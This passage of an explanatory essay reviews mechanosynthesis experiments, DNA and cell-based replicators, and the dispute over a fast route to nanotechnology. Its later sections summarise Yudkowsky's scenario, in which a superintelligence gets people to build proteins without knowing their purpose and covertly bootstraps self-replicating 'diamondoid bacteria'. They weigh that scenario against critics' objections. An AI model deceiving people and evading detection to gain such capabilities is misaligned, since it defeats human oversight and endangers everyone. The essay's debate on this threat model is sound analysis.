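The team then redesigned the tool to only remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. The researchers used the tool to cut an L-shaped pit about ten atoms in size. When one operation left a loose silicon atom on the surface, they removed it with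 another tool, which is a simple form of error correction.

These results answer Smalley's two objections for these reactions. No extra fingers held the surrounding atoms, and the carbon did come off the tool. He was partly right about what the chemistry would require, because the end of the "finger" is a carefully designed molecule, but it works in a vacuum, where he doubted such chemistry was possible. His prediction of a very short list of reactions still fits the experiments well. So far they have consisted of removing hydrogen, removing silicon, and adding a carbon pair to silicon or to carbon.

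### Whether anyone else has done it

No outside laboratory appears to have reproduced these experiments. Everyone who wrote the third paper works or has worked for CBN Nano Technologies, which has filed patents and wants to sell products based on the technique. The company treats the underlying data as its intellectual property, though academics may ask for them. Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who have promoted molecular manufacturing for decades, co-wrote all three papers. *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM* (Thanabalasingam, 2026), the abstract of a talk by a member of the company, still listed the first paper as submitted for peer review in June 2026.

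The researchers also identify their products indirectly, by comparing pictures with computer simulations and with the tool's changed appearance after use. This is reasonable, but it leaves some room for error. For example, the simulated picture of the four-atom chain has a dark line that the real picture lacks, which Cowie and colleagues attribute to limited resolution.

The papers do report failures and misplaced atoms, and the same products appear repeatedly, which makes a simple mistake less likely. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an article for readers interested in cryonics, considers the results substantial support for Drexler's side. Those readers have reason to hope he is right, since they expect molecular machines to repair frozen bodies one day, but even this article lists independent replication as an open question.

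### How long a billion atoms would take

At one operation a minute, with one atom per operation, a billion-atom device would take about 1,900 years to build. CBN's tools place two carbon atoms at a time, which would halve that. The one-minute figure is an assumption, because the papers give yields but no time per operation. The true time is probably longer, because the team takes a new picture after every small step and checks the result with another tool.

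For a billion atoms placed in pairs, the total depends on how long each operation takes:

| Time per operation | Time working one at a time | Operations needed in parallel to finish in a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 950 years | 350,000 |
| 10 minutes | 9,500 years | 3.5 million |
| 1 hour | 57,000 years | 21 million |

Drexler's arm would perform a million operations a second, 60 million times the rate in the first row of the table. The table also does not account for mistakes. If 7 per cent of 500 million operations failed, there would be 35 million faults to find and repair.

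Each molecular tool can be used only once, but there would be enough of them. With one usable molecule on every 5,000 square nanometres of silicon, 500 million would fit on 2.5 square millimetres. Using many tools at the same time is much harder. A chip could carry many pyramids, but they would all move together, while the molecules land at random, so when one pyramid was directly above a tool, nearly all the others would be in the wrong place. The company would need either thousands of separately controlled probes or a way to arrange the molecules in a regular grid.

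### What a molecular factory would still need

Speed is only one of the gaps between these experiments and a machine that could copy itself:

| Requirement | Results by mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| Solid three-dimensional parts | Chains of up to four carbon atoms, and pits about ten silicon atoms in size |
| A range of elements | Carbon added, hydrogen and silicon removed |
| Moving parts | None |
| Tools that recharge | Each molecule works once |
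| Many tools at work together | One operation at a time |
| Tools that make tools | None |

A diamond gear needs thousands of bonds in three dimensions, many of them beneath other atoms. Nobody has shown that present tools can build more than a few atoms high, or build on diamond at all. The gear also has to come off the surface it was built on and turn without sticking to the gear next to it. Drexler's designs assume room temperature, where atoms would vibrate far more than they do at 77 kelvin.

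The last row of the table matters most for self-replication. Chemists make the tool molecules in ordinary glassware, and technicians shape the silicon chips using semiconductor industry methods. The instrument also needs a vacuum chamber, liquid helium or nitrogen, electronics and a team of scientists. It makes none of these things, so its closure is practically zero. A better carbon tool would not raise it unless the system could also build some of its own tools.

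### Copies made of DNA

Biological molecules are softer and less precisely positioned, but they assemble in water at ordinary temperatures, trillions at a time. DNA is especially useful because its strands stick to matching strands, so researchers can design pieces that join only in a chosen order.

Paul Chaikin and the late Nadrian Seeman led a group at New York University that used this to copy small structures. In 2017 they described flat tiles of folded DNA that joined to form rafts. A raft attracted loose tiles that matched its own and held them side by side. Ultraviolet light fixed the new tiles to one another, and warming then released them as a new raft. Each original produced more than 7 million copies in 24 cycles, an average growth factor of about 1.93 per cycle. Perfect doubling would have produced nearly 17 million.

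The rafts copied only the order of the tiles. The researchers supplied the ready-made tiles and the heat and light that drove each step. Lionel Penrose's wooden blocks worked in much the same way, with shaking in place of heat and light. The DNA rafts are much smaller and can multiply much further, but they depend just as much on a supply of ready-made parts.

In 2023 the same group published *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots*, which describes a DNA device about 100 nanometres across. The device picks up two parts, folds to bring them together, holds them while light joins them, and lets go. It can also put together a copy of itself. This comes closer to a tool that makes tools than anything CBN has shown. But it too works on DNA parts that people have designed and made, and it moves only when someone changes the temperature or switches on the light. It cannot make DNA strands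 or build its own copying instructions into a harder material such as silicon.

### Xenobots and synthetic cells

Xenobots are small clumps of living cells from the embryos of the African clawed frog. They have no nerves or muscles and swim by beating tiny hairs. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported that xenobots in a dish of loose frog cells swept some of the cells into piles. A large enough pile grew hairs and became a swimming xenobot, which could gather cells in turn.

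Without intervention, the clumps rarely produced more than one or two generations of offspring. The researchers used a computer to search for a better shape, and it found a C shape that resembles Pac-Man. Clumps with that shape could produce up to four generations of offspring before the process stopped.

A xenobot copies an arrangement of cells. People supply the cells, which contain almost all the complexity, and keep them in suitable water. A xenobot doesn't produce new cells to replace those it has collected, so the line dies out without a fresh supply. In the terms NASA's team used for factories, this is assembly from supplied parts. The result is striking in biology because no known animal or plant reproduces by pushing loose cells together, but it brings machines no closer to making their own parts.

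Bacteria with artificial genomes make their own parts. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute built the whole genome of a simple bacterium from chemicals and put it into an existing cell of a related species, which then lived and divided using the new genome. In 2016 the institute cut the genome down to 473 genes, including 149 whose functions were unknown. The minimal cells had irregular shapes, and in 2021 researchers reported that restoring a few genes made them divide normally.

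Such a cell copies everything it contains, including its genome and the machinery that reads it, and its daughters can do the same. People supplied an existing cell to start with, so they did not have to build that machinery. They also supply a rich broth with many of the building blocks that a tougher organism would make for itself. A cell with fewer genes is therefore simpler but more dependent on its surroundings, or, in Zuse's terms, it needs a more elaborate frame.

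Other researchers are trying to build cells from purified molecules instead of changing living ones. In 2018 a Dutch and Spanish team put DNA into tiny bubbles of fat, where it directed the production of proteins that copied it. Only the DNA was copied. The team supplied the bubbles, the raw materials and the ribosomes, the large molecular machines that make proteins. A ribosome consists of more than 50 proteins and several long strands of RNA, a relative of DNA, so making one inside the bubble is much harder than copying a short piece of DNA.

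Living cells thus remain the only microscopic systems that make complete copies of themselves from simple materials. Neither cells nor the artificial systems can make a computer chip, a motor magnet or a solar panel. The dispute about a rapid route to nanotechnology is over whether an AI could use cells or the artificial systems to build something that can make these products.

### From proteins to stronger machines

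Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks a superintelligence could take that route quickly. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he imagines an AI that designs proteins and gets people to make and combine them without understanding their purpose. The proteins form a crude molecular factory, which builds better machinery out of stronger materials. The end product is what he calls diamondoid bacteria, which multiply using sunlight and elements from the air.

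Drexler had sketched a similar order of development in Baum, starting with molecular machines that work in liquid, followed by limited control over where reactions take place, and then systems with more control. He presented it as a coordinated engineering programme with many stages. Yudkowsky claims that a mind far better than any human engineer could pass through those stages quickly and without being noticed.

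He starts by noting that life already contains molecular machines that replicate. Evolution can improve them only through small changes that each leave a working organism, so it may have missed much better designs that an engineer could reach directly. He also argues that living things are weak because relatively weak forces hold proteins in shape, whereas strong bonds hold diamond together throughout. He points out that since 2020, when DeepMind's AlphaFold accurately predicted the shapes of many proteins, critics have less often doubted that a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold.

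A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 in the essay *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots: deadly threat or dead-end?* He found hardly any experimental progress towards building in diamond. He also doubted that an AI could replace the missing experiments with calculation. The computation needed for an exact quantum calculation rises so steeply with the number of particles that chemists have to use approximations and test how accurate these are. An AI would therefore need laboratories, materials and time, which would give people more chances to catch it.

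In a second essay, titotal disputed the comparison between flesh and diamond. Strong bonds already hold a protein's chain together, and the weaker forces between its parts let it fold and change shape. An enzyme has to change shape to grip a molecule, alter it and let it go. Replacing all those weak forces with strong bonds would make the protein harder, but it might no longer work.

*Grey goo is unlikely*, a 2023 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that a microscopic machine would have to deal with the same chemistry that shaped living things, and that cells are already very good at this. They find food in dirty surroundings, repair damage and replace worn parts. Some also make hard materials where these are useful. Diatoms build shells of glass, and certain bacteria grow magnetic crystals of iron oxide. To outcompete cells, a machine made of diamond would need to match all of these abilities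 as well as being stronger.

Supporters of Yudkowsky's view can answer that a dangerous machine need not be better than a cell at everything. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds, even though they cannot lay eggs or feed on seeds. The comparison is fair for a machine built in a factory. It is less helpful for a replicator, which has to carry its own manufacturing equipment and copy itself, something aeroplanes cannot do.

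Yudkowsky's general answer to experimental delay is that a superintelligence would learn far more than people do from each result, so it would need far fewer results. The delay depends on how many experiments have to wait for the result of an earlier one, as with trial runs in a chip factory. If a design needs 200 rounds in sequence and each takes a week, the work lasts nearly four years, however fast the designer thinks, while ten rounds would take ten weeks. Running thousands of tests in parallel could reduce the number of rounds, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody has built such a machine.

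### What the 2026 results change

titotal's observation that experimenters had got almost nowhere needs an update. A laboratory now reports reliable carbon placement with a mechanical tool, and new bonds between one piece of carbon and the next. If other laboratories confirm this, it will be hard to maintain that mechanosynthesis is impossible in principle. The carbon was on silicon, however, and a four-atom chain lying across a groove has little in common with a block of diamond.

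The experiments also give some evidence of how far calculation can replace testing. Blue and colleagues correctly predicted that a cage with carbon in place of germanium would keep its carbon pair and pull out silicon. The calculated strengths of the two bonds that might have broken differed by 0.3 electronvolts (a unit of energy). In the original tool they differed by only 0.03 electronvolts, too little to predict which would break. If anything, the difference pointed slightly towards the tool taking its carbon back, yet the carbon nearly always stayed on the prepared surface. Chemists with much better methods might have predicted this, but these researchers needed an experiment to find out.

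The time the work took also supports titotal's argument. In 2008, Freitas and Merkle published a set of proposed tools for building in diamond, and the first carbon pairs in these papers appeared 18 years later, on a different material. Some of that time reflects a lack of money and interest, which a determined AI could perhaps overcome. Some of it went into problems no one had solved on paper. For example, before settling on the silicon chips, the company tried to form flat probe tips inside the microscope, and a single usable tip could take from a few hours to a month.

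CBN used large machines from existing industry to control a few molecules in a cold vacuum. It did not start with proteins in water and work towards stronger materials, so none of this tests the first step of Yudkowsky's route. The results make his destination somewhat more plausible, but nobody has yet shown a protein machine building in diamond, or any other way to get there from a living cell.
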